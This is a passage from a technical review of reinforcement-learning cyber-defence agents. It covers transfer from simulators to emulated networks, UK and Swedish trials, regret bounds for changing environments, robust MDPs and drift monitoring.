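Training with 1 percent noise made the policy more cautious. It waited in 94 percent of its decisions, compared with 85 percent for the other graph policy, presumably because it had learned that a single alert is weak evidence. Against the guided attacker with users present, it lost 4,157 points to its own defensive actions, about two-thirds fewer than the other policy, and 1,655 to the attacker's damage, only slightly more. It still lost twice as many points as doing nothing. Training with more noise might have helped further, since 1 percent was well below the false-alert rates in the cyber range, but the researchers didn't test this.

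Against the exploratory attacker, the policy trained with noise was the only automated defender to beat doing nothing. With users present, its average return was 2,278 points higher than that of doing nothing, but its returns had a standard deviation of 4,745 points. About 30 episodes were spread over four settings, so each average comes from only seven or eight episodes, and the lead could be due to chance.

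Doing nothing did well against the guided attacker because that attacker compromised few valuable machines. The ranking also depends on how much an organisation cares about intrusions compared with downtime. If $w$ is the weight on the attacker's damage, the policy trained with noise breaks even with doing nothing, with users present, when

$$2{,}883w = 1{,}655w + 4{,}157$$

which gives $w \approx 3.4$. Intrusions would have to count more than three times as much before the agent was worth using against this attacker. Against the exploratory attacker, the break-even weight is about 0.7. Nyberg and colleagues say a rise of roughly 30 percent would be enough against the guided attacker, which is about right for the episodes without users but not for those with them.

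Against the exploratory attacker, the people did best, losing about a third as many points as the best agent. Against the guided attacker, they averaged slightly worse than doing nothing, and only one of the three did better than that. They lost more points to the attacker's damage than the policy trained with noise did (2,141 compared with 1,655) but far fewer for using defences (815 compared with 4,157). Five episodes are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference in points lost for using defences is large and appeared with both attackers.

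### Faults on running machines

Nyberg and colleagues also published a list of things that went wrong. Their examples cover every part of the two gaps.

| Part of the gap | What happened in the cyber range |
|---|---|
| Machines | The attacker usually took over the root account, and removing that account broke the machine, so the researchers dropped this action |
| Users | Simulated users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers disabled this behaviour |
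| Attacker | In the simulator, a defender could shut the attacker out completely; in the range, the attacker's first machine lacked monitoring software by mistake, so the defender could never remove it |
| Timing | Late alerts arrived about machines that the defender had already shut down |
| Observations | Because of a mapping error, one attack step, which indicates connections to other subnets, never reached the agents |
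| Actions | Some commands never ran because the monitoring system's queue was full; an early version of the traffic block also cut off the blocked machine's own alerts |
| Rewards | The cost of a defence began when the agent sent the command, whether or not the command worked |

For several rounds, the attack tool malfunctioned, and the researchers credited the defenders for its poor performance. They discovered the fault only when they compared the defenders' results with the results of doing nothing. After that, they began each day by running the attacker with no defender to check that it still worked.

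Failed commands were a particular problem because the software treated every shutdown command as successful. Once an agent sent one, the software deleted the machine from the agent's observations, so the agent had no reason to try again if the command had failed. The machine reappeared only if it raised another alert, and then only for a single step.

An earlier attack-simulation agent recovered from failed actions more easily. In *NASimEmu* (2023), Janisch, Pevný and Lisý trained the agent in a simulator and then ran it on an emulated network of ten virtual hosts, where unreliable connections made some of its actions fail. A failed action left the observation unchanged, so the policy usually repeated the action, which was enough to recover. The researchers judged the agent's performance credible, but the test was qualitative and gave no success rate. Repeating actions would be riskier for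 a defender. If a restore had worked and only the confirmation was lost, a second restore would needlessly interrupt the user again.

### Moving a policy between simulators

Researchers can study part of the modelling gap without running any real machines, because simulators also differ in their observations and actions. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attack-simulation agents in Cyberwheel and moved them to other simulators with no further training. If $\pi_A$ is a policy trained in simulator $A$ and $s_B$ is an observation in simulator $B$, the action it takes there is

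$$a_B = \psi\left(\pi_A(\phi(s_B))\right)$$

The function $\phi$ translates the observation into a format the policy can use, and $\psi$ translates the chosen action into a command for the new simulator. Hand-written rules do most of this translation by describing each host by how far an attack on it has progressed. One version adds a neural network encoder to $\phi$, which is trained to make observations from the two simulators hard to tell apart. The training uses only recordings of random actions in each simulator and needs no rewards from the new one.

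NetSecGame is fairly similar to Cyberwheel. Agents choosing random actions succeeded there in 0.2 percent of episodes.

| Translation | Success in Cyberwheel, where the agent trained | Success in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| None, except for matching list lengths | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written rules | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Hand-written rules and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The encoder reduced the gap in the agent's success between the two simulators from 52 percentage points to 15, but only because the agent did worse in Cyberwheel. Its success in NetSecGame did not improve. A policy can therefore have a small sim-to-real gap because it is mediocre in both environments, so its score in the new environment is more informative than the size of the drop.

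In CyberBattleSim, a simulator with a very different format, the agent won all 20 episodes with the encoder and none with hand-written rules alone. Without the encoder, it in effect did nothing, because the same position in the observation list meant something different in each simulator. However, Saika and colleagues had to keep the marker for the agent's target out of the encoder, because training would otherwise have suppressed the marker. A network defender might similarly lose track of which server was important if an encoder removed too many differences between networks.

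The evidence from emulation is much weaker. Saika and colleagues compared how often the transferred policies and a policy for the emulator itself used each type of action. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from the emulator policy was 0.085 to 0.087 for the translated policies and 0.111 for the original one. Two policies can use the same mix of actions and still succeed at very different rates. The researchers leave full emulation tests to future work.

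### A simulator built from network measurements

Another way to narrow the gap is to measure a running network and build the simulator from the data. Le and Stadler (2026) did this in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* for a small industrial network with three supervisory machines and two controllers that each run a water tank. They emulated the network in containers and added ordinary traffic from operators and equipment.

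The defender receives six packet counts every 30 seconds. It can wait, reset one supervisory machine, reset one tank's process or reset everything. A reset removes an intruder by restarting the component and changing its address and login details, but it can interrupt production. The reward formula counts a tampered tank as 10 points per step, an exploited machine as 1.5 and a machine reset as 2.

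Le and Stadler collected data from 40,000 periods of 30 seconds each, which took 14 days. The full observation function covers 52,500 combinations of state and defender action. Taking about 2,000 measurements for each combination would have required around 100 million periods, or about a century. They therefore simplified the observation function so that packet counts depend only on what the attacker is doing in that period. The simplified function omits any change in traffic after a reset, such as when the supervisory machines receive a controller's new address.

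The best defender estimates the hidden state with a particle filter, which keeps 500 guesses about how far the attack has progressed on each component. At each step, the filter moves every guess forward using a model of the network and the attacker, then favours the guesses that best fit the new packet counts. If an intruder has exploited a certain machine in 350 of the 500 guesses, the policy receives a probability of 0.7 that the machine has been exploited. Two simpler defenders use the packet counts directly, one from the latest period and the other from the latest four.

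Training for 5 million steps took about an hour in the simulator. It would have taken nearly five years in the emulator, at 30 seconds per step. Le and Stadler then ran each defender in the emulator for 20 episodes against each of three attackers, one of which avoided components that the defender had recently reset. The defender with the particle filter did worse than in the simulator, as they expected, because the simulator was only an approximation. It still did better than the two simpler defenders and came close to one trained with full knowledge of the network's state. Le and Stadler plotted these results without giving the averages, so the exact drop is unclear.

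The test covers a fairly small shift, because the simulator's data came from the same emulated network and the defender had trained against the same three attackers. Le and Stadler did not test other configurations or types of attack. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the particle filter also relies on a description of how the attacker behaves. A different attacker could make the filter's estimates wrong even if every packet count was accurate. Ordinary changes could also cause errors. If the plant's operators began reading the tank levels twice as often, the filter might mistake the extra traffic for an intrusion.

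### Trials in the UK defence programme

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme from March 2022 to March 2025. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, led the research on new defenders, which involved more than 100 contracts and over £20 million. The results are harder to assess than the Swedish ones because public reports on the programme include few measurements.

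The programme's main transfer test moved agents from PrimAITE, a simulator, to PalisAIDE, a much more realistic environment on virtual machines. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (April 2025) explains that other companies trained the agents and QinetiQ, a defence company, evaluated them independently. Both environments represented a military communications network with several kinds of user and two types of attacker. The evaluators measured how well users could complete their missions and checked whether the defender did harm when there was no attack, which had been a serious problem in the Swedish study.

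QinetiQ tested the best agent from PrimAITE in PalisAIDE and found that the two environments were configured differently. It concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust, but published no scores. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 conference paper that reported some success with this transfer after significant engineering effort.

Another ARCD project tried to reduce the modelling gap from the beginning. Frazer-Nash (2024) describes CAESAR, a combined simulator and emulator in which the agents' observations and actions follow those of real security tools. The defender acts through Elastic's commercial security agent, so an action it learns in training corresponds to a command it can later issue. By February 2025, the programme was planning its first exercise to test this defender against human attackers, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025).

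The newsletter also describes two projects that moved closer to military equipment. In one, the companies BMT and ADSP worked with the government laboratory to install a group of learned defenders on a stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's control system. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls the result a "world-first demonstration" on a representative military control system, though this is the contractor's own assessment. In the other, early field trials on a drone system showed that a defender's responses could be integrated with the equipment, which is necessary but doesn't show that the defender chose the right responses.

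### Production use at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, there was no public evidence that any company or government was using a defender trained by reinforcement learning to respond to attacks on a production network. Either could have installed one without announcing it, but the teams with the most realistic tests still describe their work as research. Nyberg and colleagues say their approach is "far from being practical" for a real organisation, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alerts. Le and Stadler plan to move to an industrial testbed next and have not yet included safety constraints.

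The UK has followed its ARCD research with a two-year contract, Autonomous Defensive Cyber, which aims to turn that research into operational tools. GovConExec's *Frazer-Nash to Advance Cyber Situational Awareness Under New UK Defense Contract* reports that many of the earlier projects had reached early trials. The new contract focuses on helping people understand what is happening on a network, and teams of people and AI are a later aim. The contract is not evidence that a learned defender is in use.

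Emulation also leaves out much of what would happen in production. Crate restored the same snapshot of the network before every episode, so changes could not build up between episodes. The simulated users followed set schedules, and an attack was under way in every scored episode. On a company network, most two-hour periods would presumably contain no serious attack, and a defender that kept reacting to false alerts would cause downtime without preventing anything. The 134 episodes, about 11 days of operation in total, are good evidence of how a policy copes with the initial move out of a simulator, but they cannot show how it would perform after months of patches, new staff and changes to the alert rules.

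## Mathematical limits on learning in a changing environment

Without long trials on real networks, theorems about reinforcement learning give some idea of what to expect. They bound how much a policy can lose when its simulator is slightly wrong, and how well any learning agent can keep up with a changing environment. Most assume an environment much simpler than a company network.

### How much a small modelling error can cost

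Suppose a defender earns 1 point for every step that a network stays in service, and the discount factor is 0.99. If nothing can go wrong, the return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now suppose the real network has a 1 percent chance per step of failing permanently, which the simulator left out. The return falls to

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 50$$

An error of one percentage point in a transition probability has halved the value of the network.

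The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, sets a ceiling on such losses. It compares the returns $V$ of one fixed policy in two environments, such as a simulator and a real network. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest difference between their rewards for any state and action. Let $\epsilon_P$ be the largest share of probability that would have to move from some next states to others to make their transitions match. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then

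$$|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, which is 100 in the example. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that transition errors are multiplied by the square of this horizon and reward errors only by the horizon itself. A wrong transition can occur at any of about 100 steps and eliminate all future reward each time, whereas a wrong reward affects only its own step. In the example, a reward error of 0.01 can therefore cause a loss of at most 1 point, while the lemma allows a loss of 99 points from a transition error of 0.01.

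| Chance of permanent failure per step | Return | Loss | Largest loss the lemma allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 2% | 33.6 | 66.4 | 198 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 83.2 | 495 |

The network is worth only 100 points, so the lemma's bound exceeds the largest possible loss once the error is a little more than 1 percent. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) replaced it with a bound that is exact in the worst case and grows more slowly than the error. The losses in the table also grow more slowly than the error, because a network that has already failed can't fail again. They are the largest losses that transition errors of the same size can cause. If the simulator and the network start in the same state and diverge with a probability of at most $\epsilon_P$ per step, the probability that they have not diverged after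 $t$ steps is at least $(1-\epsilon_P)^t$, and their rewards are identical until they diverge.

Ordinary changes in a network are much larger than 1 percent. The patch in the Yawning Titan example moved about 17 percent of the probability from the attacker's success to its failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, even the exact bound would allow a loss of 94 points out of 100. That patch helps the defender, so the bound is of little use for predicting the patch's actual effect. The bound is also a worst case over every state, including states the policy never visits.

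A shorter horizon reduces the damage. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 1 percent chance of failure at each step lowers the return only from 10 to 9.2. But an agent trained with such a short horizon would largely ignore slow intrusions.

The survey also covers a version of the lemma for simulators built from recorded data. This version adds a second error term, which grows with the difference between the policy being tested and the policy that collected the data. A simulator fitted to a cautious defender's logs may therefore predict that defender's results well but be unreliable for a retrained one that blocks traffic more often. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that the existing bounds are already tight, so better results have to come from changing the simulator's training objective rather than from sharper analysis.

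### Measuring the loss over many changes

The simulation lemma compares two fixed environments. When the network changes repeatedly, researchers instead measure how much reward an agent loses by lagging behind. Let $f_t(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in episode $t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\pi_t$ be the policy the agent uses in that episode. Over $T$ episodes, the dynamic regret is

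$$\text{D-Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_{\pi} f_t(\pi) - f_t(\pi_t)\right)$$

The older measure, static regret, compares the defender with the best single policy for the whole period. Suppose a defender can restore either slot 3 or slot 8 every five steps, and the payroll server moves from slot 3 to slot 8 after 50 of 100 episodes. As in the earlier example, the defender loses 20 points per episode if it restores the right slot and 980 if it restores the wrong one. A defender that always restores slot 3 has a static regret of zero, because always restoring slot 8 would have lost just as many points. Its dynamic regret, before scaling, is 50 × 960 = 48,000 points.

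How low the regret can be depends on how much the environment changes. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, use two measures. $L$ is one more than the number of changes, and $\Delta$, the variation budget, is their total size:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{\pi} \left|f_{t+1}(\pi) - f_t(\pi)\right|$$

Replacing one laptop a day for a year adds about 365 to $L$ but perhaps very little to $\Delta$, whereas moving the payroll server adds 1 to $L$ and a lot to $\Delta$. Some papers, including *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keep separate budgets for changes in the rewards and in the transition probabilities.

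### Sliding windows and restarts

An agent can adapt to change by discarding old data or giving it less weight. A sliding window keeps only the most recent $W$ episodes, a restart discards all data every $W$ episodes, and discounting gives older data less weight. Choosing $W$ is difficult because if it is too small, the agent has too little data to learn well, and if it is too large, much of the data is out of date.

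A rough calculation shows how often a learning algorithm should restart in a changing network. Suppose it restarts every $W$ episodes out of $T$, and let $\Delta$ be the total amount of change over those $T$ episodes. In a network that doesn't change, a good algorithm's regret over $W$ episodes is about $\sqrt{W}$, so learning from scratch $T/W$ times adds about $T/\sqrt{W}$ of regret in total. Outdated data adds up to about $W\Delta$, because the effect of each change can last until the next restart. Balancing the two terms gives $W = (T/\Delta)^{2/3}$ and a total regret of about $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

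If the changes are few but large, an agent that restarts on a fixed schedule has more regret than one that restarts only when the network changes. Suppose a network changes nine times in 10,000 episodes, so $L = 10$. An agent that knew when the changes happened and restarted only then would have a regret of about $\sqrt{LT} \approx 316$. One that restarted every 100 episodes, the best fixed interval, would have a regret of about $L^{1/3}T^{2/3} = 1{,}000$. (These figures leave out constants and the size of the network.) Wei and Luo note that fixed windows and fixed discounting can't do better than $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ either, even when $L$ is known.

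All these methods have to be tuned to $L$ or $\Delta$, and a company has no way of knowing next year's changes in advance.

### MASTER

Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, doesn't need this information. It runs several copies of an existing learning algorithm on different timescales. The existing algorithm must work well in a stable environment and supply an optimistic estimate of the best reward currently achievable.

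MASTER divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the last. In a block of 16 episodes, for example, one copy of the learning algorithm runs for the whole block. MASTER also schedules shorter copies at random. In the simplest case, it starts a four-episode copy in each group of four episodes with probability 1/2 and a one-episode copy in each episode with probability 1/4. Only the shortest copy scheduled at a given moment chooses actions and learns, while the others pause.

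The short copies are meant to find improvements that an established policy would miss. Suppose a decoy used to fail on a company's main server, so the agent stopped trying it. If an administrator then installs a different operating system, the decoy may become the best defence available. The agent won't discover this unless it tries the decoy again, which a fresh copy does because it tries every option from scratch.

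MASTER runs two tests and, if either detects a change, discards what it has learned and starts over. The first compares a copy's average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. No copy should beat that estimate by much in a stable environment, so a large excess means that some policy has become better. The second checks whether rewards have fallen well below the estimates, which means that the current policy has become worse.

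In most of the settings Wei and Luo study, the dynamic regret is at most about

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\ \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and factors for the size of the problem. This is also the lower bound. No algorithm can improve on how these expressions grow with $T$, even if someone tells it $L$ and $\Delta$ beforehand.

However, the omitted factors are very large. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) included them in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* and proved that MASTER's tests can't detect any change unless the horizon $T$ is at least 1.24 billion. At two hours per episode, as in the Swedish cyber range, a horizon that long would take about 283,000 years. If the quantities in the tests vary over only a tenth of their possible range, the minimum rises to about 313 billion. Below these minimums, MASTER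 restarts at random.

MASTER's guarantee takes even longer to become informative. Regret over $T$ episodes can't exceed $T$, because each episode loses at most 1. For a million episodes, MASTER's bound is at least 1.4 billion, and it stays above $T$ until $T$ reaches about $4 \times 10^{14}$. Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested MASTER on problems with a single state and occasional sudden changes, and methods that restart when a change-point test detects a change consistently did better. Wei and Luo's theorem is correct, but it describes how regret grows over extremely long periods and gives no assurance about a defender's first ten years.

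### Why steady change prevents an agent from catching up

Designers of learning algorithms normally aim for regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can achieve this if the environment changes steadily.

Rewards are noisy, so an agent needs about $1/d^2$ episodes to tell apart two policies whose average returns differ by $d$. If the best policy changes every 100 episodes, the agent can't reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.1 before the next change, so in the worst case it keeps losing about 0.1 per episode. The formula $\sqrt{LT}$ gives the same result, since $T$ episodes contain $L = T/100$ changes and $\sqrt{LT} = T/10$. Gradual drift can cause the same loss. If returns shift by 0.001 per episode, the total shift is $\Delta = 0.001T$, and $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} = 0.1T$.

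Gerogiannis and colleagues state that, in general, regret can grow more slowly than $T$ only if gradual changes die away or the gaps between sudden changes get longer over time. A company network meets neither condition, because patches, staff and attackers keep changing.

Learning can still be useful when regret is linear. An agent that loses 0.1 per episode forever may be far better than one that never updates and loses 0.9 per episode after the first large change. The comparator is also unrealistic, since it has the best policy for each new network immediately. Obtaining the 100 episodes is a more practical difficulty. A company may install patches every week but experience only a few serious attacks a year, so its defender could go through dozens of changes without a single attack to learn from.

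### The computation needed after one change

An agent that knows exactly what has changed in its environment must still work out how to respond. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) studies how much computation this takes. It considers a minimal change to an MDP, which moves some probability from one next state to another for a single state and action. One such change can alter the best action in almost every state, because when a state becomes more valuable, so does every route to it.

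"The Complexity of Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning" proves that, in the worst case, keeping an approximate value up to date takes nearly $S \times A \times H$ time per change, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. This is about as much work as solving the problem again. The result holds even if the algorithm only has to distinguish a best return of at least $H/4$ from one of at most $H/100$. The paper suggests that once further exploration stops helping, restarting from scratch may be better than repeated small updates.

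The proof turns a search problem into an MDP. The problem is to determine whether any set in the second of two large collections is contained in a set from the first. In the MDP, the agent chooses a set from the first collection, lands on a random element of it and earns a reward if that element also belongs to the current set from the second. A few small changes to the MDP replace the current set with the next one. An algorithm that could update values quickly after such changes would therefore solve the search problem quickly.

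Adding an action is much easier to handle. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm that takes about $H^5/\epsilon^3$ time per added action, apart from logarithmic factors, to keep the value accurate to within $\epsilon$. The number of states doesn't appear in this formula. A new action can't lower the best achievable value, so the algorithm can ignore small increases and revise each value a limited number of times. A new type of decoy would only add an action for the defender. A new machine would usually also change what happens after the defender's existing actions, because an intruder could pass through it.

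The lower bound assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which has since been disproved. SETH concerns $k$-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with at most $k$ variables in each clause can be made true. It states that for large enough $k$, no algorithm is substantially faster than trying all $2^n$ assignments of the $n$ variables. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves $k$-SAT, for any fixed $k$, in time that grows more slowly than any exponential $2^{cn}$. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this disproves both the ordinary exponential time hypothesis and SETH. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the refutation separately. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

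Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem rules out fast updates only if SETH is true, so it no longer rules anything out now that SETH has failed. Fast updates still may not exist, because, as Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, and nobody appears to have found a fast update method. The link between updating an MDP and the set problem also survives, but the argument now requires another reason to believe that the set problem is hard. One candidate is the orthogonal vectors conjecture, a related assumption about searching lists of binary vectors. According to Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, the conjecture is still open, because SETH implied it but SETH's failure doesn't disprove it.

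The new algorithms don't make any practical problem easier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's method is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

The bound would not be much of an obstacle for small networks. If each of CAGE 2's 13 hosts could be clean, partly compromised or fully compromised, there would be about 1.6 million states. Solving the whole problem again would take about 23 billion operations (1.6 million states × 145 actions × 100 steps), which a modern computer can do quickly. With 40 hosts there would be about $10^{19}$ states, making this infeasible. Defenders for networks of that size rely on neural networks that approximate the values, a case Papadimitriou and Peng left open.

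### Robust MDPs and the price of caution

Instead of following each change, a defender can use one policy that is acceptable across a whole range of environments. A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible ones and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[G(\pi)\right]$$

The equilibrium defender from the server-and-backup game solved a problem similar to a robust MDP, but only the attacker's behaviour was uncertain. The uncertainty set in a robust MDP can also cover patches, faults and unreliable commands.

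The problem becomes manageable if the worst case for each state and action can be chosen separately, an assumption called rectangularity. Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published this approach in 2005. The value of a state then satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')V(s')\right]$$

which an algorithm can solve by repeated updates, much like an ordinary MDP. The guarantee holds even if the network changes at every step, provided it never leaves $\mathcal{U}$. The agent doesn't have to detect the changes or learn from them.

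This protection can sacrifice service unnecessarily when the set is too wide. Suppose the defender of the network worth 100 points could instead shut half of it down, which removes all risk and earns 0.5 points per step, or 50 in total. If the chance of permanent failure is at most 1 percent per step, keeping everything running earns at least 50.3 points on average, so the robust policy keeps the whole network running. If a cautious engineer raises the limit to 2 percent, that minimum falls to 33.6 and the robust policy shuts half of the network down. If the true chance is zero, the company loses half its service without reducing any risk.

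Rectangularity makes policies even more cautious because it allows every bad event to happen at once. Suppose a defender considers ten office computers in turn, blocking each one or leaving it open. The defender loses 2.5 points per step for a blocked computer and 7 for a compromised one, as in the Swedish cyber range. Each open computer normally has a 10 percent chance of being compromised. A new exploit could raise that chance to 40 percent for only one of the ten, but nobody knows which.

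The rectangular policy considers each computer separately, and any one of them might be vulnerable. Leaving that computer open could lose 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points, more than the 2.5-point penalty for blocking it, so the policy blocks all ten and loses 25 points per step. But only one computer can be vulnerable, so leaving all ten open loses at most 2.8 + 9 × 0.7 = 9.1 points on average, even with the exploit in use. The rectangular policy loses nearly three times as many points and cuts ten people off from the rest of the network.

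An engineer could write the restriction to one vulnerable computer into $\mathcal{U}$, but could then no longer calculate the worst cases separately, and finding the best policy can become intractable. Choosing $\mathcal{U}$ is also difficult. If it is too narrow, a real change will fall outside it and the guarantee will not apply.

### Where company networks break the assumptions

The sharpest of these results apply to environments with a small number of states that the agent can fully observe. Wei and Luo bound MASTER's regret in such environments by about $\sqrt{H^5SALT}$ when the reward per step is between 0 and 1. The largest possible regret is $HT$, so the bound is uninformative until $T$ exceeds $H^3SAL$. CAGE 2 has 100 steps ($H$) and 145 actions ($A$). Even if only 1,000 states ($S$) mattered and the network changed once ($L = 2$), $T$ would have to exceed 290 billion episodes, compared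 with the 25,000 for which Bates and colleagues trained their agents. The 290 billion figure excludes the constants that Gerogiannis and colleagues restored.

Assuming that rewards and transitions are linear functions of $d$ known features removes the number of states from the bound, which becomes about $\sqrt{d^3H^4LT}$. With 52 features, one for each bit in a CAGE 2 observation, the bound would become informative after about 2.8 billion episodes. There is no evidence that network attacks follow this linear model.

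MASTER's tests are hard to apply to a live defender because they use the reward from each round, which the defender normally doesn't receive. An engineer could estimate the reward from the alerts, but then a change to an alert rule would look like a change in performance, and the defender would seem to be doing well when an intruder set off few alerts.

Wei and Luo also assume that all changes in the environment are fixed in advance, as patches and office moves roughly are. An adaptive attacker chooses its next move after observing the defender, which makes regret misleading. In the server-and-backup game, suppose the defender always watches the server and the attacker always hits the backup machine. The defender loses 5 points per round. In hindsight, it would have lost nothing by watching the backup machine, so the regret is 5 points per round. But if the defender had watched the backup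 machine, the attacker would have hit the server. Regret therefore compares the defender's result with one that no defender could have achieved.

Real networks don't reset between episodes. For learning without resets, Wei and Luo assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited average time. MASTER keeps its best guarantee only if it is given this limit or the amount of change in advance. Otherwise, its regret bound has an additional $T^{3/4}$ term. Some security failures violate the assumption because no sequence of actions can bring stolen data back.

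Recent work has relaxed some of these conditions without removing the main obstacles. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a Transformer trained on enough data can imitate a learning algorithm for changing environments and match the growth rate of Wei and Luo's bounds. This connects the theory to the kind of neural network that defenders use. The Transformer's regret bound still includes the regret of the algorithm it imitates, so the large constants remain.

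Training a neural network is also a nonconvex problem, so an algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than any nearby while a much better one exists elsewhere. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) explains that guarantees on dynamic regret are much harder to obtain for nonconvex problems, and that some existing guarantees assume a subroutine that can solve the optimisation problem at each stage. Researchers often use a weaker measure, sliding-window local regret, which tests whether small adjustments could still improve the average result over recent rounds. The paper proves that sliding-window local regret can be low while dynamic regret grows linearly, even in convex problems.

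Suppose the best value of an alert threshold is +1 on odd days and −1 on even days, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. A threshold of 0 minimises the average loss over any two consecutive days, so an agent that uses it cannot improve by the local measure. Its loss is still 1 every day, while an agent that switched between +1 and −1 each day would have a loss of 0.

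## Detecting that the network no longer matches the training data

MASTER detects changes from rewards, which a defender on a live network normally doesn't receive. To find out whether a policy is out of date, an engineer needs a monitor, a program that runs beside the agent and compares current events with those in training. There is a statistical limit on how quickly any monitor can detect a change. A harder problem is that an intrusion and a software rollout can both differ from the training data.

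### What a monitor can watch

The simplest monitors check the agent's inputs. If an administrator turns on a noisy alert rule, alerts become more frequent than in training, and a monitor can detect the increase without a record of the agent's actions.

Other changes show up only in transitions, meaning what follows a given observation and action. Suppose Restore always worked in the simulator but fails half the time on the real network. Compromised hosts and restore commands were both common in training, but a host was never still compromised after a restore. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes state-based OOD execution, in which the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training, from environment-based OOD execution, in which the states are familiar but the environment responds differently.

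A monitor can also track the errors in the agent's forecasts or the outcomes of its decisions. Outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they are the hardest to get. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that standard drift detectors usually follow a model's error rate, so they need true labels, which are costly. In network defence, many labels are never available because undiscovered compromises go unrecorded. Restoring a machine can also erase the evidence of whether an intruder had been there.

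Missing labels make a decline look smaller than it is. Suppose a defender stops 90 of every 100 intrusions until a change in the network lowers this to 60, and staff eventually discover a quarter of the intrusions it misses. Before the change, the recorded successes and failures are 90 and 2.5, a success rate of 97 percent. Afterwards they are 60 and 10, or 86 percent. The true rate fell by 30 points, but the recorded rate fell by less than 12, and that drop became visible only after the investigations had finished.

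Some faults can be found without statistics. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats OOD detection as only one part of monitoring, which should also cover sensors, context, data flow, and the model's speed and outputs. In the Swedish cyber range, checking that every sensor still reported and every command returned a result could have revealed the full queue and the mapping error.

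Other changes, such as payroll moving to another CAGE 2 host, may not affect the inputs or the transitions, so someone has to enter them into the monitor.

### Forecast errors that rose while rewards held steady

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a forecast $V(s)$ of the return they can expect from state $s$. The temporal-difference error measures how far one step departs from that forecast:

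$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a defender expects a return of −20, restores a server for a penalty of 1, and reaches a state from which it expects a return of −19. With a discount factor of 0.99, the temporal-difference error is −1 − 18.81 + 20 = 0.19, so the step went almost as expected. If the restore fails and the defender now expects −40, the error is −1 − 39.6 + 20 = −20.6.

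In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) recorded temporal-difference errors while an attack-simulation agent learned on a simulated network of 12 machines. They calculated the errors from a separate forecast for each action. At two points in training, a scripted defender patched the weakness that the agent was relying on most. The average error rose six- to eightfold and then quickly returned to its earlier level. Reward per episode dipped only briefly from its usual level of about 470, because the agent found other routes, so someone watching only the reward could have missed both patches.

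When the simulator kept resetting compromised machines at random, the error stayed between 0.003 and 0.006, compared with 0.001 to 0.003 on an undisturbed network, and reward fell to 60–70% of normal. A spike followed by recovery therefore suggested a single change that the agent had adapted to, while a lasting rise suggested continuing disruption.

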